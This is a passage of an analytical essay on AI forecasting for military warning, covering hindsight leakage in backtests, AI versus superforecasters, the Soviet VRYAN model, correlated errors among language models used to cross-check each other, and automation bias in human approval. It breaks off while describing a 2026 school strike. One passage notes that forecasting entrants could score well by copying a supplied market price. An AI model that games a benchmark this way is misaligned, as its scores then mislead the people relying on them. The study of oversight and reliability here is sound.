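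The ministry could leave out forecasts that it acted on, but that would remove most of the high ones and leave a record of quiet days. It would be better to ask the model for two forecasts, one assuming that the reserves stay at home and one assuming that the government calls them up. The minister needs both anyway to choose between those options. But only the forecast that matches the government's choice can be compared with an outcome, and forecasts of this kind are still new. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

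### Tests that contain the answer

Since live records take so long to build, developers test models on past events, which can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a developer asks a language model, as if it were January 2022, whether Russia will invade Ukraine within 30 days. If the training text runs to 2025, it contains thousands of accounts of the invasion, and an instruction to ignore them will not reliably remove their influence. A search tool can cause the same problem by finding an article updated after the event.

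Models that use only numerical data can also benefit from hindsight. An analyst may include blood supplies as an input because they turned out to matter in a past invasion that is also one of the test cases. Developers also use hindsight when they tune a model on its test cases, as happened with the rough-set model that scored 0.96.

Old data are also cleaner than new data. People compile the main conflict datasets by hand from news reports, so even preliminary figures arrive weeks after the events (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025, *From newswire to nexus*). A test on 2019 that uses the final corrected figures gives the model information that nobody had in 2019. Mittermaier and colleagues partly corrected for this by imitating the delay. For forecasts covering 2018, they used no data from after October 2017, and they trained the model for December 2018 only on cases whose outcomes were known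 by October 2017.

Asking about events that have not happened yet is the surest way to avoid the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, cites this as an advantage of ForecastBench, a continuously updated test in which AI systems assign probabilities to future events. The disadvantage is that the predictions can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

### How well conflict forecasts have done

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, these forecasts were less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Conflict models have also struggled to beat simple rules. The VIEWS team ran an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths from fighting. Hegre and colleagues report that, on common measures, most entries did worse than a model that predicted no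 change anywhere.

Predicting no change is usually right because most peaceful places stay peaceful and most wars go on. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths from fighting. A forecast of no change misses every new war, yet it can still have a good average score. The sophisticated models had the same weakness. According to Hegre and colleagues, they tend not to predict outbreaks of fighting in places that were peaceful before. The minister's model would have to predict such an outbreak.

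Croicu and von der Maase explain that the best predictor of violence is past violence, but a model that relies on it extends existing patterns into the future and can't predict when a new war will start or an old one will end. News reports might contain earlier signs of these changes, so the two researchers trained language models on reports about pairs of armed opponents. This predicted escalation and de-escalation better than conflict history did. But they used the 25 pairs that appeared most often in the news, so the test covered only conflicts that journalists were already following closely.

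Past violence alone predicts where fighting will occur surprisingly well. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) used only past violence to forecast violence across Africa for 36 months, and only the best combination of VIEWS models did better, by a small margin. The model's AUC was 0.93, which means it ranked a randomly chosen violent case above a randomly chosen peaceful one about 93% of the time. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that turn out to be violent, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, was only 0.27. As with the alarm that was "99% accurate", violence was so rare that most of the cases the model flagged were peaceful. The high accuracy of DynAttn's country forecasts may also be due in large part to wars that were already under way.

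A ministry may not have to accept an opaque model to get the best forecasts. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* concluded from the earlier VIEWS contest that complex models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best single tools, and that their opacity was a challenge. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) reports that a deep neural network beat earlier systems on 36 months of past data. But Mittermaier and colleagues think deep learning has not yet lived up to its promise in this field, probably because there are too few conflicts to learn from. Their combinations of decision trees beat simple forecasts based on conflict history, though they are also hard to follow because they contain so many trees.

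Early language models did badly at predicting conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on five countries in Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024. For each month, the models chose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths. In a second experiment, they also received a summary of the previous three months' news and recent weekly death counts.

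Without the news, GPT-4 chose the right label for Sudan in 75% of months, but the paper's other measures for Sudan match those of a model that gives the same label every month. The same is true of an 83% score for Somalia, based on the predicted deaths, which Nemkova and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4 had learned useful patterns. Adding news reduced the average error in monthly deaths from 176 to 97 for Iran but increased it from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The results for Ethiopia and Israel are less usable because the tables give identical figures for experiments that should have differed. Both models had probably seen text about some of the test months in training, which makes the poor results stronger evidence of weak forecasting.

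### AI against expert forecasters

Today's AI systems are far better at forecasting than earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

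A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus compared professional forecasters with bots more directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That gap is much too small to distinguish from luck, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the contest results support the change of mind.

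AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people at answering the questions in these contests, but most of those questions are quite unlike the minister's. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how AI compares with people, but I agree that results on mostly short-term questions are weak evidence of how well a system can predict a war that may start next year.

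Another difference is that ForecastBench entrants get help from other forecasters. They receive the current market price for each market question, and a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar bet amounts to a 30% forecast by the crowd. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the 527 entrants tested. An AI system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the price. A ministry studying secret intercepts has no market price to copy. Alexander, who is enthusiastic about AI forecasters, also thinks researchers still need to learn how much worse these systems do on less traditional questions.

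Human experts don't have a proven record of predicting invasions either. An analyst who has watched one rival for 30 years may never have seen it start a war, and the same calculations apply to her record. If the AI system and the analyst disagree about an attack, neither has a record that shows which is more likely to be right.

### The Soviet model that scored the risk of an American attack

In the early 1980s, a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", sent Soviet leaders a monthly score meant to warn of an American nuclear strike. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in part in 2015, describes how it worked.

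VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The model measured Soviet power against a fixed value of 100 for the United States. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. At 40, the country would become dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee its security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

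The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that this impressed the leaders, since almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model seemed scientific. But it could not establish how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had based contingency plans on the model or that the model was tied to military plans. The case therefore illustrates the kind of model a government might come to rely on, but it does not show that VRYAN nearly started a war.

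Checking VRYAN's arithmetic might have revealed no errors. The board thought an accurate model would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. American simulations suggested that after such an attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The inference from vulnerability to the risk of attack was weaker. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior. They could have tested this assumption against the years from 1945 until 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union.

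An inspector could also have checked the weights. The model's factors were reportedly those that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, a long war in which industrial output mattered a great deal. The inspector could easily have halved the weight on economic factors to see whether the score stayed near 45. If it had jumped to 60, the leaders would have learned that the apparent danger depended on a questionable choice by the model's designers.

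The inputs to Soviet warning in general also needed checking. The FBI noted that double agents under American control had sometimes passed on material that could suggest preparations for a first strike. This material may never have reached VRYAN, but a careful inspector would have wanted to trace the source of each alarming item.

VRYAN's track record would not have helped much in judging its predictions. It produced about 60 monthly reports between 1979 and 1984, and no attack came. By the 3/n rule, 60 months without an attack rule out only monthly chances of attack above about 5%, and 5% a month is nearly an even chance over a year. A Soviet leader could have cited this record whether he believed war was close or thought the idea absurd.

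The Soviet response could also have helped create the danger that the leaders feared. When NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise of November 1983, Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. If NATO had raised its alert in response, Soviet analysts would have seen more of the signs they were looking for. The officers in charge of the exercise did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had relied on instinct and had no guidance about what the Soviet moves might mean.

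In 1984 two official American estimates stated strongly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence did not support such confidence, and a later CIA study (1997) also concluded that the view that Soviet fears were genuine was closer to the truth. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released papers suggesting that some Soviet leaders may have been exaggerating their fear for political advantage. More than 40 years later, people still disagree about how to score the American estimates.

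The board's remedy doesn't require a track record. The board wanted analysts to give each explanation of the rival's behaviour a rough probability and to say how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have thought that propaganda was the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour and still advised against provocative exercises, because wrongly dismissing genuine Soviet fear would have been so dangerous. The minister could use the 70% estimate in the same way, and look first for steps that would help if an attack is coming but wouldn't provoke one if it isn't.

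### Forecasts sealed before the event

The VIEWS team has shown how to run a test without hindsight. In June 2024, 13 teams submitted forecasts of monthly deaths from fighting between July 2024 and June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, says that the organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known. Hegre and colleagues published the rules and model descriptions at the start of the forecast period, so nobody could change the test to suit the results. They also asked for forecasts of past years, because one year gives limited data and scores vary a lot over time.

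Defence ministries could do the same in secret, lodging a hash of each forecast with an outside body. Suppose a group of allies had their models forecast attacks between 200 pairs of states every month. They would agree beforehand on what counts as an attack and keep the forecasts of 0.1% as well as the high ones. They would also collect forecasts from analysts with the same secret data and from simple rules such as "no change". If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack in a given month, the allies would see about 2.4 attacks a year and need 12 or 13 years to collect 30.

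By then every model in the trial would be long out of date. The allies could cheaply keep the old versions running beside the new ones to learn whether newer models forecast better. They could also score more frequent events, such as border clashes, partial mobilisations and recalled ambassadors. This would produce results within a year or two and show how quickly the models' skill declines as events become rarer. Officers playing the rival could plant false signs in copies of the data to see how easily they could fool each model. Because a warning can change the outcome, the allies would have to record what each government did after a forecast and separately score the cases in which it acted.

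The case for relying on tests would be much stronger if the models predicted new wars better than both the analysts and the simple rules, even when officers planted false data. Showing this would take a long time, but a few years might be enough to expose a bad model. A model that detected 90% of attacks would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing at least four of the first five. If a model missed that many, the allies could withdraw it without waiting for the other 25 attacks.

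## Whether agreement between several AI systems is evidence

A minister who can't wait decades for a track record could put the same question to several AI systems and see whether they agree. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, say they want armed forces to base their trust in AI on this kind of cross-check.

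Hill and Blair expect that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will be able to understand it. One of their examples is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If a future system proposes a campaign plan of this kind, Hill and Blair think any explanation it gives may be like a parent's story about Santa Claus, satisfying but untrue. The commander must then follow a plan she doesn't understand or risk losing to an enemy who trusts its own AI.

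Their opening example fits this claim less well. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched through enemy territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman understood the plan but predicted disaster. He obeyed, and the city fell. A strategy can be surprising without being hard to explain, so some creative plans may come with reasons that people can check.

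### Two gates borrowed from the artillery

Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, analyse the same problem. A recommendation passes the first gate in their proposal, "calibration by consensus", if the systems converge on it. Artillery crews similarly fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance.

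The second gate, "calibration by disagreement", is based on how gunners expect their first shells to miss, note where they land, and adjust their aim. When AI systems give conflicting recommendations, people would look for the cause, such as a bias or faulty data. Both gates would run at machine speed, so people would need to step in only when the systems disagreed.

The analogy is limited because known physics determines the right firing solution, so two crews who get the same answer have probably both calculated correctly. They will still hit the wrong place if the same observer gave both of them the wrong map reference. The second gate has a bigger problem, because gunners who see a shell land 200 metres short know how to correct their aim, but a minister who sees one system recommend a strike and another recommend waiting learns only that they differ. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army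 War College publication, makes the related point that the usual grounds for trusting a military system, such as good data and validation, help least when its output is a plan or a prediction.

### How much a second system adds

Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability e. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one system's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The chance that both are wrong on a question is

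e² + r·e(1 − e)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated mistakes coincide, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. If each system is wrong 10% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Systems agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 86.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

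If two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 6%. Systems with more correlated errors also agree more often, so a commander might find them more reassuring even though their agreement is weaker evidence.

The difference is larger for rare events. The model described earlier detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. Because attacks happen in one month in 1,000, an alarm from it meant a 9% chance of attack. Suppose a second model with the same accuracy raises an alarm in the same month. In 100,000 months, both would raise alarms before about 98 of the 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, they would also raise false alarms together in about 10 quiet months, so a double alarm would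 mean a 91% chance of attack. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they would share about 504 false alarms, and the chance would be 16%.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. They hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea on a simplified anti-missile system in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 tests before entering the experiment.

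Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from one another.

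In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI systems wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, against 115 expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting could correct a mistake that only one program in a group made, but not one that two of the three shared.

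### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a ministry, which would naturally buy the most accurate models. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the pattern, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error.

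A panel of many models can contain surprisingly few independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and chose to include sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only a small part of the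 shortfall.

The best evidence for Hill and Blair's view comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave problems to four models from different companies. On a set of 500 competition problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and those unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. An open-ended mathematics problem has endless possible wrong answers, so mistaken models rarely give the same one, while a multiple-choice question has only a few. On the science questions, the models also shared habits, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question called for another.

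Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers. Two systems that both answer "Will the rival attack within 30 days?" incorrectly must agree, because the only options are yes and no. A campaign plan can take many forms, so if three systems separately proposed the same river crossing on the same night, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence, though all three might have taken it from the same staff college textbook.

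Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often a whole panel fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematical problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but a ministry should compare pairs and also count how often all the models in its panel fail on the same problem.

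The study closest to the minister's problem used forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions about real events to three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure does not belong in the formula above, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two unrelated forecasters who always gave probabilities near 50% would therefore have highly correlated errors too. A clearer warning sign is that all three models, on average, overestimated the probability of events. If models used for military warning had the same tendency, three of them might agree on a false alarm.

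### Common texts, methods and feeds

Spiro suggests that models make errors together because they learn from much of the same public text, share a basic design, and go through similar training on human feedback. The problem can also mislead them all, as it did Knight and Leveson's students. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 30 numerical estimates from different small models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in the answer key explained little of this.

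Buying AI systems from different companies gives a ministry only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined pairs drawn from 15 models, using a general version of the formula above. In one comparison, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share also depended heavily on how often each model was wrong, so a second system from a new supplier could make matters worse if it is less accurate than the first.

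Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models and found that repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was only a weak sign of correctness, and least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

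AI systems in a defence ministry may agree because they use the same data. Suppose two firms build warning models by different methods, but both models use the same count of railway wagons near the border. If a rail strike strands wagons there, both give a high probability of attack. Their agreement reflects only the misleading count they share. An enemy who sends false radio messages can likewise shift the predictions of every system that uses the same radio intercepts.

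Giving systems different evidence may therefore do more than giving them different designs. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that a group of AI forecasters did much worse when all its members were given identical evidence than when they shared between 30% and 70% of it. For the minister, one system could analyse satellite images, another intercepts and a third economic data. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence than if all three had used the same material, although each would have less information to work with.

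### A plan that only one system recommends

The consensus gate could reject the plans that Hill and Blair want it to let through. If Grant and Sherman had been two AI systems, they would have disagreed, and Grant's plan would have failed the first gate. Suppose three independent systems would each recommend a sound conventional plan 90% of the time, but a sound unorthodox one only 40% of the time. All three would recommend the conventional plan 73% of the time and the unorthodox one about 6%, so the gate would mostly select plans that an experienced officer could have written.

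The right answer can be in the minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found better evidence that a dissenting model can be valuable. They looked for the best way to average several models' forecasts on 113 real-world questions. Removing Grok 4 from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were valuable because they differed from the others, and requiring strict consensus would have lost that benefit.

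Hill and Blair's second gate sends disagreements to people for scrutiny. Liu's results support treating a split as a warning. When models wrote programs that all behaved the same way, the programs passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the models split. But the reviewer can't tell from a split which system is right. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing the best model for each question, and they achieved almost none of the possible gain. Hill and Blair also say that "only AI outputs surviving independent cross-checks reach a commander", and that people will struggle to understand the most creative plans. The reviewers would therefore get the cases they are least able to judge, and would probably choose the familiar option.

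A better reply is to change what the systems have to agree on. One system could propose a plan and the others could look for ways to defeat it, since a system may recognise a good plan that it would not have produced itself. They could also check parts of the plan. In Grant's case, separate systems could have estimated whether the army could feed itself from local farms and how quickly the enemy could gather its forces. The commander could then take an unusual risk without also relying on faulty estimates of supplies or timing. These checks would help less with the part of the plan that depended on how the enemy's generals would react.

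The amount of agreement required should also depend on the action it would trigger. Li and Hai point out that requiring unanimity blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones. In their tests, setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and allowing for shared errors, reduced losses by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. For a strike that could start a war, it makes sense to require unanimity and accept the loss of some good plans. For sending another reconnaissance flight, an alarm from one system should be enough.

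### Measuring shared errors on the task itself

The ministry cannot learn from these experiments how often its own systems share mistakes about its rival. It could find out by having them forecast frequent events, such as border clashes, and counting how often they are wrong together. If each of two systems is wrong 10% of the time, 200 forecasts should produce about two joint errors if the systems are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. That difference is large enough to distinguish a useful second opinion from a nearly redundant one, and collecting the forecasts might take only a few months.

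The ministry should vary the data and the methods separately. One pair of systems would use the same data and different methods, another the same method and different data, and a third would differ in both. If only different data reduced the number of joint errors, the ministry should spend on new sources rather than more models. Buyers may also be able to select for variety in advance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the wording of 38 models' answers to unrelated questions and used the differences to choose groups of five. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

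Evaluators can detect some shared errors before the outcome is known. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no shared contradictions would not show that their errors are independent.

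Testing systems on frequent events can't fully establish that their errors are independent, because systems that make different mistakes about border clashes may still make the same mistake about an invasion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Agreement between systems could therefore never provide the near-certainty that some people demand for a decision about nuclear weapons.

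For a conventional warning, the officers who plant false signs to test each model could also test whether the systems are independent. They would put a false mobilisation in one source, such as the wagon counts, and see how many systems raise an alarm. If only the systems that use that source raise one, the others are a real check. If all of them do, the ministry should treat their agreement as a single piece of evidence.

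## Whether people who approve machine outputs really check them

Hill and Blair want people to step in when AI systems disagree. Wood wants handlers who notice when an opaque system is about to misbehave, and most nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will decide whether to launch. Each of these safeguards relies on someone who can overrule a machine and does so when it is wrong. A signature on an approval form is evidence of a check only if the signer would have refused to approve a bad output.

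Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, such as if the minister struck on a false 70% warning. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, such as if the minister ignored troops at the border because the model gave 5%. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine does better. A ministry has to worry about both, because training officials to doubt false warnings could also make them doubt true ones.

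### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In a simple task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

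In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that they changed their answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

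But it was fairly sensible for participants to defer to an extensively tested adviser, since on average they got only 2.65 out of five right in the practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice better. When the advice led them to change a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, the share of changes for the better ranged from around 50% for those with the least background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

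Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences.

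The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) as for one described as still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but that is so only if the descriptions are true, and in this experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. A vendor who described a poor system as extensively tested might mislead the cadets more easily than the civilians.

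Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but in many of those rounds the participant had probably already given the answer the AI recommended. They write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, those should make up about half of the easy rounds with AI advice, or roughly 780 for the civilians and 260 for the cadets. They report 1,592 and 516, which is close to all of the easy rounds with advice. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians do, but it provides little evidence of how often either group rejects good advice.

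The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and they took part three years after the civilians. An aircraft's tail is also much easier to check than a forecast, because the minister's staff have no guide that shows what a rival's real intention looks like.

A more accurate warning model might lead people to check its outputs less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the model be right 200 mornings in a row has little reason to examine its next warning closely.

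### An imaginary adviser in a Taiwan crisis

Senior officials are harder to recruit for experiments than cadets. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The participants were technology and regional experts rather than leaders, and the AI adviser that proposed military options to them was hypothetical.

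The experts hesitated and immediately asked about the system behind the options and why it recommended them. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Because the AI was one more adviser they had to learn to trust, Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that it might slow decisions down. But the discussion also raised the danger that people would defer to the AI too readily. One expert compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might not want to contradict either of them. The department that owned the AI could also gain influence, and the Defense Department has more money than most to build one.

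This is useful evidence about what experts think they would ask for, but weaker evidence about what they would do, because nobody had to act on the advice and there was no comparison group without it. People who ask good questions in a seminar may ask fewer of them several days into a real crisis.

### Two warnings with different chances to check

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

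Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. His reasoning could also have been wrong, since an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts. But he had reasons from outside the satellite data to doubt the warning, and he could use them without tracing how the computer had reached its conclusion.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in Iraq in March 2003 had little information with which to check the system's output. The software classified the returning aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and the aircraft's signal identifying it as friendly had probably failed. According to the British military's accident summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. The equipment that would have connected them to the wider air picture was still in transit, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Horowitz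 and Kahn describe this accident and the shooting of the American F/A-18 soon afterwards as a cascade of human and machine failures. A software error started it, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings made it worse.

It seems unfair to blame the Tornado shootdown on the Patriot crew's psychology alone. Someone with one screen, one minute and no second source can't check much, however sceptical she is. The minister with a 30-day warning has more time than Petrov had, but may have less to check the warning against if the embassy, the analysts and the model all depend on the same intercepts.

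The Vincennes case shows that people can also wrongly overrule a machine. Data from the ship's Aegis system contradicted what crew members were reporting. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification, but that probably overstates what the system did.

Whether people refuse a machine's output also depends on what happens to those who do. Petrov said he was reprimanded for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. Investigators need such logs, but an officer who saw this might conclude that it was safer to pass the next warning to superiors.

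### Press reports about Lavender

The best-known claims about hasty human approval concern Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. These claims come from the press, and the army disputes them. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army approved the system's wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

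The army said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their account, the important factor was how much uncertainty the commanders had decided to accept.

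If the original figures were right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrong names. Someone who approved every name without looking would have been right 90% of the time, so a high share of correct approvals would not show that anyone had checked. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision came earlier, when a commander chose the threshold, and reviewing individual names would not correct a badly chosen threshold.

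### The strike on the school in Minab

The best documented recent case concerns a single target in an air campaign that relied heavily on AI. People approved the target, and outsiders then spent months trying to learn what the AI had contributed. The case did not involve a strategic forecast, so it can't show how ministers treat warnings of war.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, reports at least 157 killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

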